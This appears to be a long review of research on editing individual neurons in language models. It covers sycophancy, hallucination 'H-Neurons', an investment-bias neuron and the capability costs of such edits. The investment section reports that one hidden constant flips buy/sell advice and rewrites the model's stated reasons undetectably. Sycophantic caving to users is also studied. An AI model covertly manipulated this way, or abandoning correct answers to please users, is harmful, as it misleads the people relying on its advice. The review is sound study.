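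In the second situation, the user's only message contains a false claim, such as the earlier one that London is the capital of France. Removing ten neurons did harm here, as Qwen3.5-2B went from correcting 51.5% of 200 false claims based on TruthfulQA to correcting none. If the scoring relied on the first word, it may have overstated the loss, as it would in the London example.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model doubt what it has just read. This leads it to correct a user's false claim, but also to abandon its own correct answer when the user objects. A simpler explanation is that removing the neurons makes the model say "Yes". The team selected them for their effect on "No" versus "Yes", and the edited model's sample replies start with "Yes" in both situations. It answers "Yes, that is correct" to the false claim and "Yes, I am absolutely sure" to the objection.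 A user could test this by asking "Did you make a mistake?", so that "Yes" would mean abandoning the correct answer. If the edited model still stood by its answer, the simpler explanation would be wrong.

The team then doubled the activations of ten neurons.

| Model | Prompts with a false claim | Corrected before | Corrected after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 used to find the neurons | 9 (56%) | 14 (88%) |
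| Qwen3-4B | 50 new prompts | 22 (44%) | 36 (72%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 from TruthfulQA | 98 (49%) | 126 (63%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 200 from TruthfulQA | 103 (52%) | 176 (88%) |

The abstract gives only the smaller model's rise from 52% to 88%. The text that introduces these results describes them all as Qwen3-4B's, so readers could easily attribute the figure to the wrong model. On the same 200 prompts, Qwen3-4B gained 14 points, compared with the smaller model's 36. Qwen3-4B's gain is still too large to be explained by chance, but it is less than half of the model's gain on the prompts that the team used to find the neurons.

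All of these prompts contain a false claim, so a model that always said "No" would score 100%. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the amplified models rejected true claims, or how doubling the activations affected the "Are you sure?" test, where their explanation implies that the model would back down more often. They also do not report a random-neuron control for the sycophancy edits. Multiplying the activations by five made the text less coherent.

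Coarser edits to feed-forward layers seem harder to control. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering whole feed-forward layers sometimes reduced sycophancy, but stronger steering did not reliably reduce it further, and some outputs became repetitive nonsense. Steering attention heads gave steadier results.

### A diagnostic for where neuron edits will work

It would save effort to know in advance whether a behaviour depends on feed-forward neurons at all. Liu and colleagues propose the FFN/Skip ratio:

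FFN/Skip = |d · y| / |d · r|

Here r is the residual stream entering the last feed-forward layer, y is that layer's output, and d is the direction for the behaviour, such as "No" minus "Yes". If the stream contributes 5 to the gap between the two words and the layer contributes 2, the ratio is 0.4. A low ratio means that most of the gap is already in the stream before it enters the layer. Liu and colleagues recommend removing or amplifying neurons when the ratio is above 0.3, and adding d to the stream when it is below 0.2. They chose these thresholds after seeing the results.

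Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in how much removing neurons weakened refusals. It was much worse at predicting the effect on sycophancy. The table lists the seven models for which the paper reports both a ratio and the effect of removing 200 sycophancy neurons.

| Model | FFN/Skip | Fall in the gap between "No" and "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 69% |
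| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.32 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 81% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. Within the Qwen family, higher ratios mostly go with larger effects, but Llama-3.2-3B has the second-highest ratio and the smallest effect, and it still corrected all 16 false claims after the edit. Removing neurons worked well in Qwen2.5-14B even though its ratio is below the 0.3 threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, removing neurons reduced the sycophancy gap by 58% but had no effect on refusals, so a result for one behaviour may not carry over to another in the same model.

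The ratios may be part of the problem. They should differ between behaviours because d does, but the paper mostly lists one per model and uses the same values when discussing refusals. They also vary between tables. Qwen2.5-7B has 1.06 in one and 6.10 in another, and Qwen3.5-4B has 0.32 and 0.14, which lead to opposite recommendations. A version that counted only the feed-forward layer, as the formula does, accounted for just 52% of the variation in the refusal results.

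The advice for low ratios is no more reliable. Liu and colleagues tested it by adding a direction meant to switch a model's answers from English to Chinese. This worked in three of 19 models, and those three had listed ratios of 0.49, 0.57 and 1.03, all well above 0.2.

The same paper includes a small test of shared neurons. In SmolLM3-3B, 26 neurons appeared on more than one of the lists for sycophancy, tool use and writing code. Removing all 26 changed none of the three behaviours. This is only weak evidence against editing shared neurons, because even removing 200 sycophancy neurons from this model reduced the gap by only 5%, so any effect would be hard to detect.

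### How large a constant to add

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, a follow-up by the first author of the perturbation-probing paper, worked out how large a constant c a researcher can add to neuron j before the model breaks down. Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so what matters is mainly how far adding c w_j turns it towards w_j. If the stream r and w_j start at right angles, which is nearly true of most neurons, the cosine of the angle between them becomes

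cos θ = g / √(1 + g²), with g = c ‖w_j‖ / ‖r‖

Suppose r has length 100 and w_j has length 2. A constant of 50 then adds a vector of length 100, the same length as r, so g is 1 and the cosine is 0.71.

Liu applied increasing doses to 24 random neurons in each of eight models. In seven of them, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the text collapsed on average when g reached 1.4 to 1.8. In Gemma-3-4B it collapsed at 0.31. A useful edit has to change the behaviour before the text collapses. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply numbers when asked to add them, starting at a cosine of about 0.3, and the model's outputs began to break down at about 0.75. Gemma-3-4B's text already collapses at a cosine of 0.3.

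Adding the same constant can therefore have no effect in one model and make the text incoherent in another. Multiplication has a similar limit. Doubling an activation h_j adds h_j w_j to the residual stream, and multiplying it by five adds four times as much.

The theory is better at predicting when the text will collapse than whether a neuron can control behaviour. For 15 new neurons linked to safety behaviour, Liu predicted whether any dose would change the behaviour without ruining the text. Eleven predictions were right, but predicting "yes" every time would have been right for ten.

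### Shifting investment advice with one neuron

The most detailed test of adding a constant concerns investment advice. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, gave models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell the stock. Their bias score is

π = (number of "buy" answers − number of "sell" answers) / (total number of answers)

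A model that answers "buy" 75 times out of 100 scores 0.5.

The team used gradients to pick candidate neurons that affect the choice between "buy" and "sell". For each candidate, they used one group of companies to work out which constants would produce a range of target scores, then applied those constants to the other companies. They kept the neuron that came closest to the targets. In Qwen3-8B, the typical error was 0.038.

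| Model | Original score | Constant for a neutral score | Score after the edit | Decisions changed | Range of scores reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | −11.44 | −0.010 | 29.6% | −0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout (109B) | 0.623 | −4.43 | −0.026 | 32.5% | −0.91 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.095 | 3.55 | 0.010 | 21.1% | −0.82 to 0.62 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | 0% | −0.97 to 0.99 |
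| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.029 | 0 | −0.029 | 0% | −1.00 to 1.00 |

In all five models, the score moved steadily in one direction as the constant increased. The edited models still responded to evidence. When Park and colleagues varied the mix of news from all bad to all good, the edit shifted the point at which the three biased models switched from selling to buying, but hardly changed how sharply they switched.

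Almost all of Qwen3-8B's changed decisions went from "buy" to "sell", as intended. Its score moved from 0.575 to −0.010, which requires a net 29% of decisions to change in that direction, and 29.6% changed in total. DeepSeek's score required a net change of only 4%, but 21.1% of its decisions changed, so about 13% must have gone from "buy" to "sell" and about 8% the other way. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before answering, so a small change early on may shift the reasoning in either direction.

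The edit changes the model's stated reasons as well as its decisions. Given the same news about Boeing, the original Qwen3-8B recommended buying because of a defence contract and more efficient production, while the edited model recommended selling because of weaker cash flow and operational problems. Nothing in either answer would show a reader that a constant inside the model had changed the decision.

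Park and colleagues do not report a control that edits random neurons. The neuron they chose in Qwen3-8B may not be unique, since their ranking includes at least four neurons that could move the model all the way from always selling to always buying. Balanced news also makes the model's choice easy to change. That may be why the edit worked in Gemma-4-12B, even though Liu found that an extra normalisation step in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 strictly limits how far one neuron can rotate the residual stream. Gemma 4 may also handle this step differently.

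The team looked for side effects on seven benchmarks, with each model set to lean towards selling, be neutral or lean towards buying. The largest drop was 1.6 points, for Qwen3-8B on a test of sentiment in financial news, the benchmark closest to the edited behaviour. None of the 105 comparisons showed a significant loss after correction for multiple testing, but 14 of them compare an unedited model with itself, because Gemma and Mistral needed no constant to be neutral.

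Some side effects were improvements. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 points as the constant pushed it further towards selling, and Llama-4-Scout followed the same pattern, with smaller gains. The neurons may therefore encode something more general than the model's view on stocks, perhaps scepticism.

The right constant also depends on the task. When Qwen3-8B had to search transcripts of earnings calls before deciding, the team needed a constant of −34.42 to make it neutral, three times as large as before. This edit raised the share of the model's search queries about risks by 88%. For a task with long documents, the team used −42.34 to make the model pessimistic. The benchmark tests used the constants from the simple task, so they do not show how these larger ones affect other abilities.

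### Good and bad neurons

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tested whether scaling neurons can raise a model's accuracy. This differs from shifting an investment bias, which can move in either direction, because the model must answer more of a varied set of questions correctly. Their method, NeuronLLM, uses integrated gradients to measure each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. "Good" neurons raise this probability and "bad" ones lower it. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, the team presented each question with its options in three orders.

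To improve performance on a task, the researchers doubled the good neurons' activations and set the bad ones' to zero, and to degrade it they did the reverse. Each edit involved 100 neurons. The tasks were classifying names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. The table shows average changes relative to the original score. A model counted as understanding a question if it answered correctly in at least two of the three orders.

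| Model | Accuracy, degraded | Accuracy, enhanced | Questions understood, degraded | Questions understood, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −51.4% | +16.7% | −66.5% | +31.0% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −54.2% | +22.8% | −66.2% | +18.9% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −33.0% | +9.2% | −40.0% | +7.1% |

LLaMA 2-7B's average accuracy was 54% before editing, 26% after the degrading edit and 63% after the enhancing edit. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the degrading edit reduced accuracy almost to chance. The enhancing edit cut the error rate by about a fifth.

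Some enhancements had very little effect. On sentiment, LLaMA 2-13B's accuracy rose by 2.9%, but the number of questions it was judged to understand didn't rise. On splitting sentences, that number rose by two for LLaMA 2-7B. Silencing only the bad neurons in that task had the opposite of the intended effect. Li and colleagues also tested earlier methods, which failed more often. One of them, TN, was meant to degrade LLaMA 2-13B on names and sentiment but didn't lower its accuracy on either.

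The way the team chose the edits favours NeuronLLM. They tried 11 mixtures of good and bad neurons, from all bad to all good, and reported the best result. These mixtures included each group on its own, so the best mixture could not do worse than either group on the measure used to choose it. The paper nevertheless presents the advantage of combining the two groups as evidence that they work against each other.

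The test sets were also small and unusual. Li and colleagues used five examples per task to find the neurons, then tested them on 100 questions, of which LLaMA 2-7B had already understood half. This split allows the score to rise or fall, but it does not resemble ordinary use. A single question changes that model's relative score for understanding by two percentage points.

Strengthening one task could also reduce accuracy on another. In a larger edit of LLaMA 2-7B, strengthening commonsense reasoning raised its accuracy by 10.7% but lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. Strengthening sentiment raised its accuracy by 10.7% and lowered commonsense accuracy by 11.8%.

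### Why amplification is not the reverse of removal

Doubling a neuron's activation and setting it to zero shift the residual stream equally far in opposite directions. Their effects on accuracy can still differ in size, because a correct answer usually depends on several things going right. Suppose a model interprets 90% of questions correctly, recalls the relevant fact for 50%, and must do both to answer correctly. If the two are independent, it answers 45% of questions correctly. An edit that made it misinterpret every question would lower accuracy by 45 percentage points, while one that made it interpret every question correctly would raise accuracy by only 5.

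This also helps explain why doubling ten neurons increased Qwen3.5-2B's corrections so much. The right response to every prompt in that test was to reject the claim, so a general push towards "No" would help on all of them. In Li and colleagues' test, the correct letter changes from question to question, so a push towards any one letter would not help.

Amplification might work best where a model has an ability but uses it too weakly. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, two models from 2019. They scaled up neurons that respond more strongly to a task than to neutral text, trying 2,016 combinations of layer, number of neurons and scaling factor on each of 12 tasks. Tasks on which the model gave the correct token a probability below 7% improved by 27.85% on average, while tasks with a probability above 10% rarely improved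 by more than 7%.

Part of that difference comes from measuring improvement as a percentage of the starting probability. If an edit raises the odds of the correct token by half, a probability of 1% becomes about 1.5%, a gain of 49%, while a probability of 50% becomes 60%, a gain of 20%. This measure makes the gains on hard tasks look more useful than they are. The starting probabilities in arithmetic were between 0.3% and 2.6%, so even the largest reported improvement, 70.3%, would leave the correct answer's probability below 5%. Amplifying the arithmetic neurons also lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 points.

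*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests adding constants to neurons whose average activation has opposite signs in correct and incorrect solutions. The full method requires some training, because a trained classifier switches the edit on when it predicts that the model will fail. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 40.9% to 54.5% on those from 2025. These percentages fit tests of 23 and 22 problems, so each gain would be three problems. Such gains are less certain than they look, because even if the edit spoiled no correct answers, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. On GSM8k, which has 1,319 test problems, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.1%, or ten problems. Adding constants to random neurons made results worse, so the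 choice of neurons probably matters, but the larger test suggests a much smaller benefit than the AIME scores.

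## Hallucination neurons: the original study and its re-test

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict when it will do so, and named them H-Neurons. Most results so far come from one team each, but several teams have tried to repeat this one. Cavus and colleagues later published a re-test on two models with 4 billion parameters.

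The work involves three claims that need different evidence. Detection means that the neurons' activity predicts false answers, which it can do without causing them. Causal influence means that changing the neurons changes what the model does. Unique location means that these neurons are responsible, rather than others that behave like them.

### Predicting false answers

Gao and colleagues fitted the sparse probe described earlier to answers from TriviaQA, then tested it on one new answer per question. The test questions came from TriviaQA and from sets of general questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap" (NonExist). For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. Each cell gives the accuracy with H-Neurons, then with random neurons.

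| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
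| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on NonExist, where they did worse. That model has only about nine H-Neurons, yet they predicted false TriviaQA answers with 70% accuracy. Other models' high scores on NonExist are hard to interpret, because a truthful response to a NonExist question has to admit ignorance or reject the question. The classifier may therefore only be distinguishing answers from refusals.

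### Scaling the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured over-compliance, their term for satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. They counted how often the model accepted a false premise (FalseQA), adopted false information from the prompt (FaithEval), gave up a correct answer when the user objected, and helped with a harmful request.

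Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the effect is linear, reducing the neurons' activity from normal to zero would therefore lower compliance by only two or three points. The effect isn't always linear, though. In Gemma-3-4B, giving in to objections became more common as the factor increased, then less common.

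Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result. However, none of the four tests measures how often ordinary answers are false. FaithEval's prompts instruct the model to answer from the supplied text, so adopting the text's claims is partly just following instructions. Gao and colleagues also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not control hallucination well enough.

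The original study reports no random-neuron control for the scaling, but an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B does. According to *Progress — March 16–25* (2026), a report from that project, raising the scaling factor on 38 neurons from 0 to 3 increased compliance on FaithEval from 64.2% to 70.5%. When eight sets of random neurons were scaled instead, compliance stayed at about 66%. On FalseQA, compliance rose by 4.8 points, while scaling three random sets again had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the neurons causally influence over-compliance in one model. But most of the FaithEval change came from amplifying the neurons, and zeroing them lowered compliance by less than two points. On 862 of the 1,000 questions, the outcome was the same at every factor.

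### Do the neurons arise in pre-training?

Developers make a chat model by training a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues applied each chat model's classifier to the corresponding base model. The classifiers predicted false answers better than chance for all six models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models.

They also ranked neurons by how much instruction training had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. Random neurons would average 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

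So the signal seems to exist before instruction training. It is less clear that these neurons are special, because the team compared the base-model results with guessing rather than with randomly chosen neurons, and random neurons also beat guessing on TriviaQA in every chat model. A neuron whose own weights have hardly changed can also respond differently if earlier layers have changed.

### How the re-test differs

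Cavus and colleagues examined Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, its medical variant. They changed several parts of the procedure.

| Choice | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 4 to 70 billion parameters | Two, with 4 billion parameters |
| Answers labelled false | Ten wrong answers out of ten, no refusals | No correct answer out of ten, refusals count as wrong |
| Unit that gets a label | Answer tokens and other tokens separately | Whole response |
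| Neurons kept | Positive coefficients | All non-zero coefficients |
| Strength of the sparsity penalty | Chosen partly to preserve TriviaQA performance when the neurons are suppressed | Fixed |
| Training questions | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, each separately |

Gao and colleagues and the re-test both required ten out of ten, although the re-test describes its labels as stricter. The new labels are looser in one way, because a model that honestly says "I don't know" ten times counts as hallucinating.

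Detection worked again, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and slightly lower scores for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues say that their margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but the two are not comparable, because theirs is the AUROC minus 0.5 and the original's is the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. They also attribute the original margins of 14.9, 15.0 and 11.0 points to a different model family, although these are the margins for Gemma-3-4B in the table above.

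A fairer comparison uses the classifier trained on TriviaQA and averages its accuracy on true and false answers. In the re-test, it scored 71.2% on TriviaQA (76.9% in the original study), 78.1% on BioASQ (71.0%) and 65.3% on NQ-Open (70.7%). The re-test therefore confirms that the classifier detects hallucinations about as well as the original study reported.

The classifiers may partly detect how long a response is rather than whether it is false. In the independent replication, when the measurement covered the whole response, the neurons' activity reflected the response's length at least 3.7 times as strongly as its truth.

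### Why a sparse probe picks arbitrarily

Suppose neurons A and B have identical scores on every answer, and the probe predicts well when their coefficients add up to 2. The coefficients could be 2 for A and 0 for B, 0 for A and 2 for B, or 1 for each. All three options give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, because the total is always 2.

Suppose B's scores are 1% higher than A's in this sample. A coefficient of 1.98 on B then has almost the same effect as 2 on A. Training favours the smaller coefficient, so the probe uses B alone. In another sample A's scores might be higher, and the probe would drop B. Which neuron the probe keeps is therefore no evidence of which one affects the model's answer.

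A dense probe's penalty is the sum of its squared coefficients. Putting a total weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of 2² + 0² = 4, while splitting it evenly between two neurons gives 1² + 1² = 2, so the dense probe keeps both.

In the independent replication, the neuron that looked most important to hallucination, with a coefficient 1.65 times the runner-up's, was a weak predictor on its own. Its AUROC was only 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. When the researchers weakened the penalty, it fell from first place to fifth. The number of selected neurons rose from 38 to 219 and accuracy rose by about four points, so the number of "hallucination neurons" also depends on the penalty.

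### Checks on whether the neurons are unique

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim of this kind. Three of them examine how the neurons were selected: whether each selected neuron correlates strongly with an unselected one, whether the same neurons are selected again when the training data are resampled, and whether a dense probe also ranks the selected neurons highly. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. Its TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

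| Questions | Selected neurons | Neurons with a close substitute | Overlap between resamples | Overlap with the dense ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose scores had a correlation above 0.7 with those of the selected one. Some of these substitutes may be rather loose, since at a correlation of 0.7 one neuron accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner, because in CETT, the score both teams used, all neurons in a layer share a divisor, which can make their scores rise and fall together.

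The overlap between resamples is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either list. For example, two lists of eight neurons that share five contain 11 different neurons, which gives an overlap of 0.45. The values in the table mean that roughly 60% to 80% of one list reappears on another. Random lists would almost never share a neuron, so the probe is detecting a real signal, but the neurons it selects vary between resamples.

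The low agreement with the dense ranking is expected if many neurons carry similar information, as in the two-neuron example. Together, these results are evidence against the claim that information about hallucination is found only in one particular set of neurons. They are still consistent with a probe detecting hallucinations, because it can predict well using any of several similar neurons.

The check for overlap across datasets and models supports the same conclusion. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four selected neurons in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. But the NQ-Open classifier still detected false BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.809, so different neurons must carry some of the same signal. Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list shared three neurons. One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also on Gemma's BioASQ list, so it is a good candidate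 for testing on its own.

### Zeroing the neurons did not make answers more accurate

The remaining check compares editing the selected neurons with editing random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions and five random seeds for each condition. The table gives the fraction of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unedited | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
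|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. The drop is statistically significant, so the neurons do have a causal effect. Doubling the neurons' output also lowered accuracy in both models. These results give no evidence that suppressing the neurons makes a model more truthful.

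The effect may not be specific to these neurons. In Gemma, editing random neurons produced a drop more than half as large as editing the selected ones did. In MedGemma, editing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the 0.9-point fall from zeroing the selected neurons. The significance tests compare the zeroed model with the unedited one, not with the random control.

The differences in procedure may explain part of the fall in accuracy. The re-test included neurons with negative coefficients, so it may have zeroed some that are more active when the answer is true. Refusals also count as wrong, so accuracy would fall if the edited model admitted ignorance more often, even if it made fewer false statements. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

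### Other attempts to reduce factual errors

Two other teams also found no benefit from scaling neurons selected for detecting hallucinations. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, scaled such neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06, but neither change was significant.

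Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors also worked poorly outside the task they were trained on. Across five models and six tasks, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the same task and 0.563 on a different one. In the re-test, every classifier transferred at least partly, and the choice of tasks may explain the difference. The re-test used three sets of factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks included moral judgements, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so their detectors had to recognise very different kinds of failure.

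*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Steering the selected neurons had no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Some of these tests could have missed a real effect because they included fewer than 50 false answers.

The same experiments may be weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that signs of hallucination are found only in particular neurons. Classifiers using 500 random neurons from the best layer came within 0.007 of the highest AUROC in every model, but these scores pool four question sets with very different error rates. BioMistral-7B, for instance, was wrong on 61% of one set and 5% of another, so a classifier could do well just by recognising which set a question came from. PMC-LLaMA-7B's overall AUROC was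 0.767, but classifiers trained and tested within a single set of exam questions reached only 0.600 and 0.586. Random neurons may therefore be better at identifying the type of question than at identifying false answers.

The most encouraging result for suppression concerns fake citations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that predict errors in a reference's title, authors, year, venue or identifier (DOI). They made the sparse probe's selection less arbitrary by adding a small squared penalty, which favours keeping similar neurons together. They also repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the runs.

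Zeroing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and zeroing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. But zeroing the venue neurons lowered venue accuracy from 41.2% to 35.1%. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each change amounts to fewer than ten references.

The control result is also puzzling, because zeroing random neurons lowered title accuracy to 59.9%, although even the largest set, 224 neurons, is only about 0.01% of the model's total. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, scaling random neurons had practically no effect. Either this model is unusually fragile or the scores vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the edit. If the scores vary that much, the gain from suppression could be luck. The intervention used only ten of the team's 50 research topics, so the team could find out which explanation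 is right by repeating the test on all 50.

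## Measured costs in general capability and side effects

An edit that improves one behaviour can make a model worse at others. Most teams check for this with a few standard tests, and many report almost no loss. SPIN, for example, hardly changed the average score on six benchmarks. But each kind of test misses some kinds of damage, and short tests also miss small losses.

### What the usual tests miss

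Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The measure needs little computation and detects small changes, but an average can obscure serious damage in a few places. If an edit divides the probability of the correct token by ten at one token in every hundred and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by only 2.3% (a factor of 10^0.01). Yet if the affected tokens are the answers to sums, the model may no longer be able to do arithmetic. Perplexity is also measured on text written by people, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

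Knowledge tests such as MMLU are multiple choice, so a model may still do well on them when it can no longer write a coherent page. Reasoning tests such as GSM8K are more demanding, because the model has to write out several steps and one mistake can make the answer wrong, but they cover a narrow range of problems.

For open-ended text, researchers usually ask another language model to rate the answers or compare them in pairs. Ratings of single answers can miss damage that builds up over a conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering vectors to restore honesty or compassion. One method added the same vector at every token. Two others changed only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary between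 good and bad behaviour.

In five-turn conversations about honesty, all three methods kept coherence close to that of an honest, unsteered model. But the uniform method made the model repeat more of its earlier sentences and phrases, which the coherence score did not reflect. In ten-turn conversations about compassion, coherence also declined with the uniform method.

Uniform steering also lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, even though the team had chosen settings that kept at least 90% of the original coherence. One of the selective methods also lowered capability when it steered Llama towards honesty. Ordinary text fell near or below the boundary, so the edit was often active when there was nothing to correct.

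### How precise a claim of "no loss" can be

All 32 scores that Qian and colleagues report for HellaSwag, RACE, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, four of SPIN's six benchmarks, are multiples of 0.005. This suggests that each test had about 200 questions, although that is an inference from the scores. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

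For Qwen2's HellaSwag score of 0.63 and 200 questions, this is 3.4 percentage points.

A comparison of two models on the same questions can be more precise, because only questions on which the outcome changes contribute to the difference. If the edit turns g wrong answers into right ones and l right answers into wrong ones, the score changes by (g − l) / n, with a standard error of about

√(g + l) / n

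Qwen2's HellaSwag score was exactly the same before and after SPIN. Perhaps no answer changed, but if ten answers improved and ten got worse, the standard error would be √20 / 200, or 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval would be −4.4 to +4.4 points. The number of changed answers is therefore as important as the two scores.

The table shows the largest loss that would still be consistent with an unchanged score.

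| Questions in the test | If 5% of outcomes change | If 10% of outcomes change |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,500 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 14,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

The same uncertainty applies to gains. SPIN's largest change on any of the six benchmarks was a 2.5-point rise in Qwen2's GPQA score. The GPQA scores are consistent with a 448-question test, so this would be a net gain of 11 correct answers, about one standard error of a single score. This gain and a net gain of three correct answers on BoolQ account for the whole rise in Qwen2's average.

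MMLU provides much better evidence that SPIN preserves capability. The full test has about 14,000 questions, and no model's score fell by more than 0.17 points. If Qian and colleagues used the full test, a loss of more than about a point in the kind of knowledge MMLU measures is unlikely. The evidence on reading and common sense is still weak, because those tests were short and MMLU measures different abilities.

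Showing that an edit lowers a model's score by less than 1 percentage point requires a long test. Suppose the edit leaves the score unchanged on average but switches 5% of answers between right and wrong. A test with about 1,900 questions then has an even chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that excludes a 1-point loss. A 90% chance requires about 5,300 questions.

### Where the costs come from

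Many neurons have several uses, so editing a neuron to change one use disturbs the others. Larger edits usually do more damage, as happened when SPIN zeroed a larger fraction of the weights.

Side effects also depend on which layers the researcher edits, and how many. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion with the uniform method, layer 29 gave the best results, but steering beyond layer 30 at high strengths severely damaged coherence. Edits in several layers add up in the residual stream. Suppose edits in 32 layers each move the stream by 2% of its length. Before later layers react, the total is about 2% × √32, or 11%, if the edits' directions are unrelated, and 64% if they all push the same way. Amplifying neurons in every layer can therefore lower accuracy when the same edit in a few layers does not.

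Zeroing a handful of critical units can make a model unusable. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed more and more of the top-ranked units until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

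| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
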